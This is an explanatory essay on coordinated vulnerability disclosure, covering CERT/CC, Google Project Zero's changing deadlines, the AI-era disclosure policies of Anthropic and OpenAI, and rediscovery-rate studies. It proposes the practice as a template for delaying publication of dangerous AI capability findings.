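# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a template for delayed publication of AI capability findings

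## How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works, and what it would delay in AI

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the usual way of handling security flaws in software. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, and publishes the details once a fix exists or a set number of days has passed. This timing is meant to balance users' need to know about the danger against the harm they face if attackers learn of it before there is a fix.

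A treaty restricting AI development would face a similar conflict. It would probably exempt research that serves safety, defence or the evaluation of AI systems ("exempt safety research"). Each government would then have to let the other parties see its exempt research, because otherwise it could continue forbidden development and label it safety. But some safety findings are themselves dangerous. To show that a model can help someone break into a power company's network, an evaluator has to get the model to do it, and the record of how would be useful to an attacker or a rival laboratory. Delaying publication, under rules known in advance, might let the parties see the research without spreading the hazard. That depends on how closely AI findings resemble the software flaws that CVD was developed to handle.

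### One flaw, from discovery to publication

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has passed on reports of software flaws since 1988. Its publication *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, while a mitigation is any measure that reduces the harm, such as switching off the affected feature. A zero-day is a vulnerability with no fix yet, so called because the maker has had zero days to prepare one. An embargo is an agreement among the people told early about a vulnerability to keep it secret until a set date.

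On 8 July 2024, the security company ESET found a fairly ordinary vulnerability involving Secure Boot. When a PC starts up, Secure Boot checks that each program's signature is on a trusted list and that the program is not on a forbidden list before letting it run. Howyar Technologies, which makes system-recovery software, shipped a small start-up program that Microsoft had signed, so most PCs would run it. That program loaded a second file without checking it. An attacker with administrator rights could put malicious code in the second file and have it run before the operating system started. The attack also worked on PCs without Howyar's product, because the attacker could bring a copy of the signed program.

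ESET was the finder. Howyar and six other companies that sold the same component were the vendors, meaning the makers who could fix it. Because there were so many vendors to reach, ESET asked CERT/CC on 9 July to act as coordinator. CERT/CC agreed on 23 July, set publication for 21 October, and had reached the affected vendors by 5 August. On 20 August the vendors sent ESET a patch to review. It fixed the reported fault, but ESET found that it introduced another with the same root cause, and the vendors sent a second patch on 28 August.

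Patching Howyar's product did not disable the old signed copies, which an attacker could still carry to any machine. Only Microsoft could add those copies to the forbidden list. In September, ESET and Microsoft agreed to move publication to 14 January 2025. Microsoft revoked the old copies that day, 189 days after the flaw was reported, and ESET published its full analysis two days later.

CERT/CC divides coordinated disclosure into six phases, of which publication is the fifth and deployment the last. In *Howyar Reloader UEFI bootloader vulnerable to unsigned software execution* (2025), CERT/CC told users to install both the new software and the new forbidden list, and warned that installing the list without testing it could make some machines unstable. The time between the release of a fix and its installation is called the patch gap, during which attackers can also read the published details.

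The same note lists 25 vendors, and CERT/CC had notified 22 of them between 23 July and 6 August 2024. A good part of the PC industry therefore kept a secret for more than five months. ESET found no sign in its monitoring data of attacks using the flaw, which is some evidence that the flaw stayed secret, though ESET cannot see every machine.

### Secrecy, full disclosure and coordination

ESET could have told nobody, or told everybody on the first day. Both courses have serious defenders.

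The case for secrecy is that attackers cannot use a flaw they do not know about, and each additional person who knows may leak it. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* includes a milder version, in which the vendor warns its own customers privately. That can work if the vendor can reach all of them, which it usually cannot for widely used or open-source software. CERT/CC points out that data on the results of secrecy are scarce because the flaws stay hidden. The case for secrecy also depends on the vendor acting without outside pressure and on nobody else finding the flaw. In *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010), Evans, Grosse and colleagues on Google's security team wrote that vendors were putting off fixes, sometimes for years, while attackers often rediscovered the same flaws with the same tools that honest researchers used.

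Full disclosure means publishing all details of a flaw to everyone at once. The best argument for it is that attackers may already know about the flaw without the finder being aware of it. If they do, secrecy protects only them, whereas publication lets users take precautions and pushes the vendor to act quickly. Other researchers can also reproduce and check the finding. However, Microsoft wrote in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) that ten years' experience had shown that exploitation becomes significantly more likely once details are public. Microsoft gave no figures, and a vendor has an interest in longer delays. Still, publication does little for users who can neither patch the product nor do without it, and it may give attackers working instructions for exploiting the flaw.

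Coordinated disclosure gives defenders (anyone who can reduce the harm) a head start before the details are published. The crux is who decides when to publish. Microsoft's 2010 definition set no deadline. It asked finders to hold back the details until the vendor had the opportunity to offer tested updates, unless attacks had begun, so a slow vendor can keep the details secret by delaying its updates. A disclosure deadline prevents this by setting a number of days after which the details are published whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC defends its own deadline in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* partly by arguing that, without one, finders feel they have no choice but to publish in order to coerce the vendor.

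AI has been shifting the balance between these positions. According to Help Net Security's *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure window* (2026), the Linux kernel project now immediately discloses any report that appears to be AI-generated. Its reasoning is the old argument for full disclosure, that attackers probably already know about anything an AI can find. Michael Catanzaro, who tracks security reports for the desktop software project GNOME, thought the rule was too harsh on maintainers and instead cut GNOME's deadline from 90 days to 30.

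### From the Morris worm to an ISO standard

The coordinator was set up before the disclosure rules were written. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread through the early internet. Communications of the ACM dates the founding of the Computer Emergency Response Team to 14 November. DARPA (1988), the US defence research agency that funded the team, announced it in December and gave it the job of helping researchers identify and repair vulnerabilities. DARPA reasoned that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house, and compared the task to dealing with biological viruses, which also requires an organised community of experts.

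A fixed deadline came twelve years later. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, announced on the security mailing list Bugtraq that from 9 October CERT/CC would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, except in extenuating circumstances. CERT/CC still uses this default, though it concedes that 45 days is hard for a large organisation and allows more time where the fix requires changes to a standard or to core parts of an operating system. The Howyar case took more than four times the default. Other finders set different deadlines, including Google's Project Zero, which is about to shorten its own, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

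In those years most people called the practice "responsible disclosure". Vendors generally took this to mean telling only the vendor until a patch came out, which implied that a finder who published earlier was irresponsible. In July 2010, Evans and colleagues argued that leaving a flaw open for years could be the irresponsible course, and that 60 days was a reasonable upper limit for fixing a critical flaw in widely used software. Microsoft dropped the word "responsible" the same month. In Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Katie Moussouris called the word too subjective and credited the new name to Jake Kouns of the Open Security Foundation. The policy changed less than the name, but it usefully made attacks in the wild a trigger for earlier publication. Moussouris chose that trigger because many independent observers can see such attacks.

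The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was already drafting a standard and had dropped "responsible" from its title. ISO (2014) published it as ISO/IEC 29147, which covers how vendors should receive reports and announce remedies. ISO (2018) issued the second edition, confirmed it in 2024 and now lists it for revision. The standard applies to vendors who choose to practise disclosure, but legislators have since made parts of the practice compulsory. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites mandates for US civilian agencies and for software manufacturers under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

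### What there is to delay in AI

The AI counterpart of a vulnerability report is a capability finding, which is evidence that an AI system can do something dangerous. The finding has three layers, which a laboratory can publish separately.

The least a developer can disclose is that the capability exists. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) stated that the company's systems had already found zero-days in other people's software. It did not name the model, give the number of flaws or explain the method.

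The next item is the capability's strength, meaning how often the system succeeds, how fast, against which targets, and compared with whom. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, made a small measurement of this kind. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* (2026) reported that he took the published patches for React, a widely used web framework, and built a working exploit in half an hour with a language model's help, a task that used to take experienced engineers days.

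The last layer, and the one an attacker wants most, is how to obtain the capability. It may consist of prompts, software that lets a model use tools, training data, or the model's parameters.

Software has a precedent for splitting a finding in this way. When CERT/CC adopted its deadline in 2000, it said it would continue to withhold exploits, Government Technology reported at the time. CERT/CC calls the general approach limited disclosure, which gives users enough information to protect themselves but leaves attackers to work out the rest. The protection lasts as long as that work takes, and Anand's half hour suggests that may be short.

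Disclosing one layer can also reveal part of another. A rival laboratory that learns a capability exists has reason to fund a search for it, and a detailed account of the capability's strength may show where to search. But a reader who receives only the first two layers has to take the laboratory's word for them, because checking a measurement usually means repeating it. This would be a particular problem for a treaty partner with reason to distrust the laboratory.

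A capability also differs from a flaw in a model. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. In one of their examples, the email-security company Proofpoint used a model to score messages. Anyone who collected enough scored messages could train a copycat model and use it to look for messages that would get past the original. The remedy was to reveal less of the scoring. Many other flaws are harder to fix, because the developer may have to retrain the model or redefine its purpose, and no sharp line separates a working model from a compromised one. Even so, a flaw means that something is wrong with the model and that its developer is responsible for fixing it.

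Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes how the security firm Calif used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites. PHP's maintainers could patch the flaw, but the model could then look for the next one just as well. This ability wasn't a fault in the model, since OpenAI wants it to find flaws for defenders. Ordinary CVD deals with the flaw in PHP but has no step for the capability that found it.

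### Four questions for every case

CERT/CC reduces CVD to two questions that participants ask repeatedly: what should I do in response to this knowledge, and who else needs to know what, and when? Splitting these into four questions helps in comparing cases from software, biology and AI: who can fix the problem, how soon can they fix it, who else will find it, and who is told about it in the meantime?

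Seven vendors and Microsoft could fix the problem with Howyar's program, but in another case CERT/CC could not work out whom to notify. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes how CERT/CC staff warned that attackers can fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. The inventors of the method did not run the affected systems, and nobody could say which products contained such a classifier. A dangerous AI capability may be closer to this case than to Howyar's, because its developer can restrict one model, but defenders elsewhere may have to do most of the protecting.

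How long a delay is worth having depends on how soon defenders can act. A deadline of 45 or 90 days makes sense if someone can usually finish a fix in that time. If no fix is coming, the deadline only sets the date on which attackers learn the details, and an open-ended delay amounts to keeping the flaw secret. In 2025, OpenAI left its disclosure timelines open-ended by default for flaws it reports to others, saying that its models would find more complex bugs that take longer to resolve.

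The chance of rediscovery is a reason to shorten the delay. In April 2026 Anand reported a flaw that let customers of an online store complete purchases for nothing, and the vendor replied that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder. With that many reports, some dishonest people may have found it too. This is only one anecdote, but Anthropic has shortened its disclosure deadline for the same reason. From January 2027 it will give vendors 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws found by its Claude models, because other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). For an AI capability, rediscovery means that a second developer's model can do the same thing, and the first developer's silence then no longer protects anyone.

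Each additional recipient told of a finding before publication may be able to protect someone, but also makes a leak more likely. CERT/CC generally tells anyone it trusts who can contribute to the solution, sometimes including operators of critical infrastructure. After the PHP flaws, OpenAI proposed to weigh an organisation's protective role, the time it needs and its ability to handle sensitive information, and to give each recipient only what its job requires, Help Net Security reported. This is tiered access, in which readers get different amounts of a finding according to need and vetting. Vaibhav Garg and colleagues at Comcast, writing for Aspen Digital, object to letting AI developers decide who gets early access to a model with strong cyber capabilities. They want public rules on who is eligible and in what order. Comcast has a stake in the answer because it runs networks that would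 benefit from early access, but its complaint is fair, since an operator left off a private list cannot tell whether the developer judged it a low priority or did not know about it.

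## Project Zero's publication deadline, 2014 to 2026

In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in widely used software, including products made by Google's competitors. After privately reporting a flaw, the team gave the vendor 90 days to fix it, then published the details even if the vendor had no fix. The team has changed the rule five times since, most recently in November 2026, when it decided that AI had made its timetable too slow.

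### Why a vendor needs a date it cannot move

When attackers exploit a software flaw, users suffer most of the loss. The vendor may lose some reputation, but fixing the flaw takes its engineers away from work that brings in money. Until outsiders know about the flaw, the vendor loses almost nothing by waiting. A publication date changes this, because customers will then learn about the flaw and see that the vendor left it open. The vendor also has to believe that the date is firm, because if a good excuse could get it another month, it would have a reason to look for one.

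Project Zero (2019) explained in its disclosure FAQ that, before adopting a deadline, its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the timing of disclosure. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Some vendors also denied that there was anything to fix. When a vendor declines to issue a patch, Project Zero treats the report as an ordinary bug, which anyone may discuss, and publishes it, so a vendor can't delay publication by calling a flaw harmless.

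Google has rarely extended the deadline. The FAQ lists 10 extensions in 2,103 cases, including for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. Project Zero credits the deadline with a 40% faster response from one vendor over seven years, and says that another vendor began releasing security updates twice as often. It names neither company, and other changes at both during that time may have contributed to these improvements.

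### From 90 days to 90+30

Project Zero first changed its deadline policy in February 2015, after a public quarrel over flaws it had published in Apple and Microsoft products when both companies missed the deadline. It added a 14-day grace period, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported. Vendors could have the extra days only if they committed to shipping a fix within them. The grace period helped in cases where a vendor's monthly update was due two days after the deadline, and publishing on time would have exposed users for very little gain.

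Those 14 days account for most of the improvement in Project Zero's record. Subtracting the later reports from its total of 2,131 up to July 2025 leaves 204 from before the grace period. Vendors missed the deadline on 35 of those (17%), compared with 60 of the 1,927 later reports (3%). But the share of flaws fixed within the original 90 days rose only from 83% to 85%. Some vendors may have used the extra 14 days just because they had them.

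By the start of 2020, Project Zero reported that vendors fixed 97.7% of the bugs it sent them in time, according to Security Magazine. That figure probably includes fixes made in the grace period. The team then turned to what happened after the fix. Until then, its researchers could choose to publish either at 90 days or once the vendor had fixed the bug, according to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. From January 2020, they waited the full 90 days unless they and the vendor agreed otherwise. If a vendor shipped a patch on day 20, its users would have 70 days to install it before Project Zero published the details.

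Project Zero also wanted more thorough patches. If a fix turned out to be incomplete, as the first Howyar patch did, the team would add the new details to the existing report, which might already be public, and would not give the vendor a new deadline.

Project Zero saw no significant shift toward the earlier patches it had hoped for, and vendors still worried that the details appeared before most users had installed the fix. In 2021 the team therefore set aside separate time for installation, a change covered in ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor that produced a patch within 90 days got another 30 before publication. If the vendor produced no patch, Project Zero published the details on day 90. For flaws that attackers were already using, the vendor had seven days instead of 90, with a possible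 three-day extension, and the 30 days for installation still applied.

### Announcing a report without its contents

Even 30 days may be too short when one company writes a fix and another delivers it. A chip designer can repair a driver, but each phone stays exposed until its maker includes the repair in an update. Willis (2025), announcing a trial for Project Zero, called this delay the upstream patch gap.

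By default, Project Zero declines requests to share its reports with affected third parties, such as the phone makers, because it had found that sharing under embargo brought a greater risk of leaks, slower patches and inconsistent criteria for who was included. Since 29 July 2025, it has instead published the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, within about a week of each report. According to The Record, the first six notices covered two flaws in Windows, one in a Dolby decoder and three in what appeared to be an internal Google product.

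Willis called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". All complex software has flaws, so learning that one exists in a given product should not help anyone find it. This argument is convincing for a single notice, but less so for a long list. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 44 open reports, of which 25 concerned the code that Apple devices use to decode images. An attacker with a capable model could infer from that where to search. The argument also applies poorly to AI capability findings, because people assume that software has flaws but not that a model has a given new capability.

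The same list has a column for the date the first user's device is known to have received the fix. The entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 closed reports. Phone makers now get an early warning that a fix may be coming, but in most cases the public still can't see when it reaches users.

### The change of 13 November 2026

In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) replaced 90+30 with "Full X", a rule under which Project Zero publishes X days after the report, whether or not a fix exists. X is currently 90 and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The new rule removes the grace period and the 30 days for installing the patch.

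The table gives the day Project Zero would publish under each version of its default rule. It covers a flaw the vendor fixes on day 47, one it fixes on day 83 and one it never fixes.

| Rule in force | Fix on day 47 | Fix on day 83 | No fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2019 | 47 to 90 | 83 to 90 | 90 |
| 2020 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 2021 to November 2026 | 77 | 113 | 90 |
| From 13 November 2026 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
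| From 2 February 2027 | 60 | 60 (before the fix) | 60 |
| From 3 January 2028 | 30 (before the fix) | 30 (before the fix) | 30 |

Silvanovich's first reason for the change is that language models help attackers find and exploit flaws faster, and make it more likely that several people will find the same flaw during the embargo. Her post doesn't estimate how often this happens. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws in its products, now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. This is only indirect evidence of how often a given flaw is rediscovered, because the total number of reports has probably grown too.

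She also argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch. They have long compared old and new versions of a program to see what the vendor repaired, and Anand's half-hour exploit shows how quickly a model can help with that. Silvanovich's working assumption, which she calls imperfect, is that no time passes between patch and exploit. On that assumption, withholding the details for another 30 days protects nobody and may give users a false sense of secrecy. Google has not applied this reasoning everywhere. Its bounty programme will start publishing the more valuable reports it receives, but will wait at least 30 days after the fix.

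The remaining reason is workload. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and the old rule required a lot of negotiation over each one. The team had to agree with the vendor on whether a flaw was fixed before it could decide when to publish. This was hard to establish for code that runs only on the vendor's servers, and it gets harder when a vendor switches off the affected feature instead of repairing it. Project Zero will still track fixes and say when one is missing, but whether a flaw is fixed no longer affects the publication date, so both sides can automate the process. A rule of this kind would suit AI findings in one respect, since developers and governments may never agree on what counts as fixing a dangerous capability. However, it would also release the details on schedule even if nobody were any safer.

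Three exceptions remain. Flaws under active attack fall under Google's separate, faster policy. Project Zero may publish early if someone else has already made the details public or if the vendor asks it to. It will also still grant rare extensions, as it did for Spectre.

Project Zero's publication deadline does not depend on a flaw's severity. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do to users but not how likely attackers are to find it. Risk depends on both, but a severe flaw does more damage whether attackers find it during the delay or Project Zero publishes it before there is a fix. If severity increases both harms in the same proportion, it gives no reason to publish sooner or later. Severity does matter to a vendor with a hundred reports and ten engineers, which has to decide what to fix first.

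### Shorter deadlines at Anthropic, none at OpenAI

Three days later, Anthropic announced a stricter policy in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). It set a 30-day deadline for serious flaws, which takes effect a year before Project Zero's, and a 45-day deadline for all others. Anthropic cited the growing chance of rediscovery and said models can now help write the fixes.

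Anthropic publishes its full rules in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. It aims to tell the public about a flaw at the deadline or when a patch comes out, whichever is earlier, and then generally withholds the full technical details for another 30 days so that users can install the patch. Project Zero has just abolished this delay because it considers it pointless. The two disagree about how many attackers can work out a flaw from its patch. The delay protects users only from attackers who cannot, so it achieves little if nearly all of them can. The number who cannot should shrink as models improve.

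Anthropic's deadlines are also more flexible. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. The deadline for a flaw under active attack is seven days, which can be extended by another seven. If a maintainer does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and it still publishes at the original deadline. It will negotiate a separate timetable for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The policy does not cover findings that no human has reviewed, including those from Anthropic's free code scanner, and Anthropic has not said what deadline applies to them.

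Setting the deadline by severity helps a busy maintainer decide which flaw to fix first. But Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about severity, so a maintainer can gain 15 days by rating a serious flaw as moderate. Enforcement is a bigger worry. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic was still holding serious reports that had passed its old 90-day deadline, and that it gave those maintainers another 30 days. That was considerate towards their users, but it also showed the maintainers that Anthropic may extend its deadlines.

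OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), dated September, keeps the open-ended approach the company announced that June. OpenAI does "not commit to strict publication timelines" and usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, it cannot reach the vendor, the vendor has not acted with appropriate diligence, or the law or the public interest requires it. A slow vendor therefore faces some threat of publication, but it can't tell when OpenAI will publish and can argue that it is being diligent.

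OpenAI does not appear to have changed this since. Its October 2026 plan for serious flaws found by AI systems has five stages and lets maintainers decide who learns first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*). The plan grew out of the PHP case, which supports both sides of the argument over deadlines. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a coalition of maintainers and security companies worked on the flaws for about two months, longer than Anthropic's 30 days plus its usual extension. In the same period, the security company Wiz independently found both flaws and reported them, whereas an attacker who found them would not have reported them.

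### Objections from vendors and maintainers

Before settling on the new schedule, Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports the most flaws. They objected mainly that a sudden change would give attackers details of flaws that vendors had not yet fixed.

Project Zero had answered a version of this years earlier. Its reports usually describe one flaw, while a working attack often needs several in a chain, so turning a report into an attack took much more work. Anyone capable of that work could probably find other flaws without Project Zero's help. A fix usually arrived soon after a missed deadline, and attackers faced a growing risk of detection once the flaw was public. The team concluded that publishing a few unfixed flaws did little to help attackers, while the deadline sped up fixes for all the others.

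The new policy weakens that defence. Silvanovich justifies the shorter deadlines by saying that models have made exploitation much faster, so the work of turning a report into an attack no longer protects users as it did. The number of unfixed flaws may not stay small either. Vendors had closed 57 of the reports on the November 2026 list, 19 of them within 30 days and 36 within 60. If vendors kept that pace under a 30-day deadline, Project Zero would publish two-thirds of such flaws before they were fixed.

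Project Zero expects vendors to speed up, and it lowered the deadline in steps to give them time. Silvanovich conceded that delay still has some value in the short term, even though attackers are increasingly likely to find a flaw before the embargo ends. Vendors have almost 14 months to prepare for the 30-day rule. Google also needs to prepare, since five of the six reports on the list that had passed their deadline without a fix concerned its own Pixel phones or Android. The oldest two dated from 17 March.

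Vendors also warned that they would fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious ones that came without a deadline. The team accepts that some already do this, and argues that other researchers should set deadlines too, so that vendors have to prioritize all reports by impact and hire enough people to handle them. Vendors would then no longer have this reason to favor Project Zero's reports, but those that can't hire would miss more deadlines. Some vendors also told Project Zero that companies might stop trying to meet a deadline if it was impossible, which was another reason for the gradual schedule.

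Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys thought the concern about priorities was fair, but told Infosecurity Magazine that "the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline". His point is that a vendor's real deadline was always the moment an attacker found the flaw, which could come before the 90 days were up, and that a longer embargo made this easier to forget.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software have a different complaint, because they have no budget and no obligation to continue. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that maintainers would "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. The security firm VulnCheck had by then counted 100,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026, more than double the total for 2025. Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had taken less than 30 days to fix every flaw Project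 Zero reported to them in 2026, except for one that took 31.

The public list supports her claim. Nine of the closed reports concern the Linux kernel or FreeType, a library for drawing text, and the slowest of those fixes took 31 days. Every fix that took longer than 60 days came from a company, including Samsung, Adobe, Apple and Google. Volunteers can often publish a fix as soon as they have written it, while a phone maker has to test it and fit it into a scheduled update. But all nine reports came from a single team known for careful work, and Hutchins was worried about the load of reports from everybody at once. Anthropic partly addresses that concern by including a candidate patch where it can and trying to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of findings. Silvanovich did not announce a similar limit on the pace of Project Zero's reports.

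## Whether delay reduces harm or shifts it: the studies

Neither Project Zero nor Anthropic published a rediscovery rate when it cut its deadline, and without one it is hard to say whether 30 days protects users better than 90. A delay gives vendors and users time to protect themselves, but it also gives any attacker who finds the flaw time to use it in secret. Researchers have tried to measure both effects for more than twenty years, but most of that work was done before language models could find flaws.

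### A simple model of delay

Suppose a finder reports a flaw today and publishes it T days later. If attackers rediscover the flaw at a constant rate r per day, the chance that at least one has it by day T is 1 − exp(−rT). An attacker who finds it can exploit it secretly until publication. On day T everyone learns about it, and the harm from then on falls on users who are still unprotected.

Let s be the daily harm from an attacker who has the flaw in secret, and P the harm publication would cause if no user had any protection. Waiting one more day is worthwhile as long as

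s × (1 − exp(−rT)) < P × (share of users who become protected that day)

The left side is the expected harm from another day of secret exploitation. It starts at zero, assuming no attacker knows about the flaw when the finder reports it, and grows with time. The right side jumps when a fix comes out and shrinks once the users who install updates promptly have done so. If nobody is becoming protected, the right side is zero, and a finder who plans to publish eventually gains nothing by waiting. This could be true of a dangerous AI capability that nobody knows how to fix.

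The rate r has to be estimated from data. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart for the policy research organisation RAND, estimated that outsiders rediscover 5.76% of secret flaws in a year, or 1.5% over 90 days at a constant rate. The highest figure in the main rival study, Herr, Schneier and Morris's *Taking Stock* (2017), is 21.9% a year for Android, or 5.9% over 90 days on the same assumption.

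Suppose that P is 100 units of harm for an invented flaw, and that half of users are still unprotected on day 60 and a fifth on day 90. Publishing on day 60 does 50 units of harm and publishing on day 90 does 20, so the extra month prevents 30. If there is a 5.9% chance that an attacker has the flaw, a month of secret exploitation would have to do about 500 units of harm to cancel that benefit, five times the harm of publishing the flaw when no one is protected. At RAND's rate, it would have to do about 2,000. On these figures, the extra month is clearly worthwhile. A shorter deadline would be justified only if r were much higher or the fix protected fewer people than the example assumes.

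### Rediscovery before language models

RAND's researchers had a private set of 207 zero-days and their exploits, spanning 14 years. Federal Times reported that 40% were still unknown to the public. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average between private discovery and public disclosure, and the median time to build a working exploit was 22 days. Ablon and Bogart found that 5.76% of these flaws also turned up in public within a year, and under 1% within 90 days.

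Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports instead. They collected 2,679 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, nearly all of high or critical severity, and treated a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. They found 340 rediscovered flaws, or 12.7% of the total. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. OpenSSL had only two duplicates among 57 flaws, but its records are unreliable. For example, its most famous flaw, Heartbleed, had been in the code for years when two teams found it within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credits only one of them.

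These figures are lower than the ones many people remember. The abstract of the first version, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), put rediscovery at 15% to 20% within a year. It also suggested that rediscovery of flaws kept by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use. When the team checked the Chrome records by hand, it found that Google's automated testing system had filed many of the duplicates and that some people had reported the same flaw twice. The revised paper dropped these duplicates and the government estimate.

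A constant rate fits none of this data well. The table compares the model's 90-day prediction from each yearly figure with the 90-day figure recorded in the studies.

| Flaws | Rediscovered within a year | Predicted for 90 days | Recorded by 90 days or three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's private set | 5.76% | 1.5% | under 1% |
| Chrome | 10.2% | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| Android | 21.9% | 5.9% | 20.2% |

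For Chrome and Android, nearly all the recorded rediscoveries came early. This is probably partly because some flaws are much easier to find than others, and several people find the easy ones almost at once. The record also stops when the vendor publishes a patch, because people then have little reason to report the flaw. If a vendor patches a flaw in two weeks, the records won't include anyone who finds it in week ten. Herr and colleagues therefore think their totals are probably too low.

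A shorter deadline prevents fewer rediscoveries when most of them happen early. If flaws are rediscovered at a low constant rate, cutting the delay from 90 days to 30 removes about two-thirds of the risk of rediscovery. In the Chrome data, 6.9% of flaws had a duplicate after one month and 9.5% after three, so the same cut would have removed only about a quarter of the risk. The Android figures are harder to use because Google supplied them by calendar month. The revised paper gives 13.9% for Android after one month, while the first version gave the same figure for 60 days.

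RAND and Herr got different results largely because they studied different kinds of flaws. RAND's set resembled what an intelligence agency might keep for its own use, and such an agency has good reason to choose flaws that others are unlikely to find. The set was also small, with accurate dates for only about 127 flaws, and other researchers can't check it because it is private. Herr studied flaws that people had reported to vendors, as finders do under CVD, so his rates are the better guide for setting a disclosure deadline.

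Both studies leave out most of the people the model is about, because attackers who find a flaw don't report it. The studies use duplicate reports from researchers to estimate how often attackers find the same flaws, and the two rates may differ a lot. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, told Herr's team that 16.9% of its most severe flaws were rediscovered, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two tiers. This is evidence against Silvanovich's view that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. But attackers may look hardest for severe flaws, in which case they would rediscover those more often than less severe ones.

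### Eleven reports in six weeks

Anand's online-store flaw, which eleven people reported in six weeks, suggests a far higher rate. After the first report, another came about every four days. At that pace, the chance that a second person finds a flaw is 81% after a week and nearly 100% after 90 days. If there were one attacker for every twenty honest reporters, which is only a guess, the chance that an attacker had the flaw would be 30% after 30 days and 66% after 90. Waiting would then be a mistake in the earlier example if a month of secret exploitation did as little as about 46 units of harm.

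One anecdote can't establish the rate of duplicate reports. People tell stories like this because they are unusual, and Anand doesn't say how many flaws only one person reported. Trying to get goods for free is also an obvious test for a bounty hunter, so this flaw may have drawn more reports than most. Herr's data included a flaw with 11 duplicates, years before language models could have found it. An estimate based on that flaw would have been far too high, because 87% of the flaws in the same data had no duplicates.

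The reports may not have been independent either. According to The Decoder, a worker who sorts incoming reports told Anand that once someone finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports arrive in waves within days. One would expect this if many people run similar tools on the same target. The danger before a disclosure deadline would then come in bursts, perhaps when a new model comes out, and a flaw that has stayed secret for two months may not stay secret for a third.

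Controlled comparisons have found little overlap in the flaws that different AI models find. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the company Echo gave Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 the same versions of three open-source projects, the same search framework and the same validation process. After Echo removed repeats and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. All three models found one of these issues, two models found another 20, and only one model found each of the other 100. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) reports a similar result for AI security scanners.

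Echo's headline figure, that 83% of the issues were each found by only one of the three models, understates how often a finder's discovery would be duplicated. Counting an issue once for each model that found it, the models made 143 discoveries, 43 of which were of issues that at least one other model also found. For someone using one of these models, about 30% of discoveries would therefore also have been found by users of the other two. The issues were also only potential flaws, and some may be harmless.

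The rate of rediscovery can also be high when overlap in one test is low, because the rate depends on how many people are searching. Suppose a single search has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw. Two searchers will rarely both find it, but if ten people each run such a search every day, the chance that at least one of them has found it reaches 95% in 30 days. If searches become cheaper and people run more of them, the rate rises even if the models' findings overlap no more than before.

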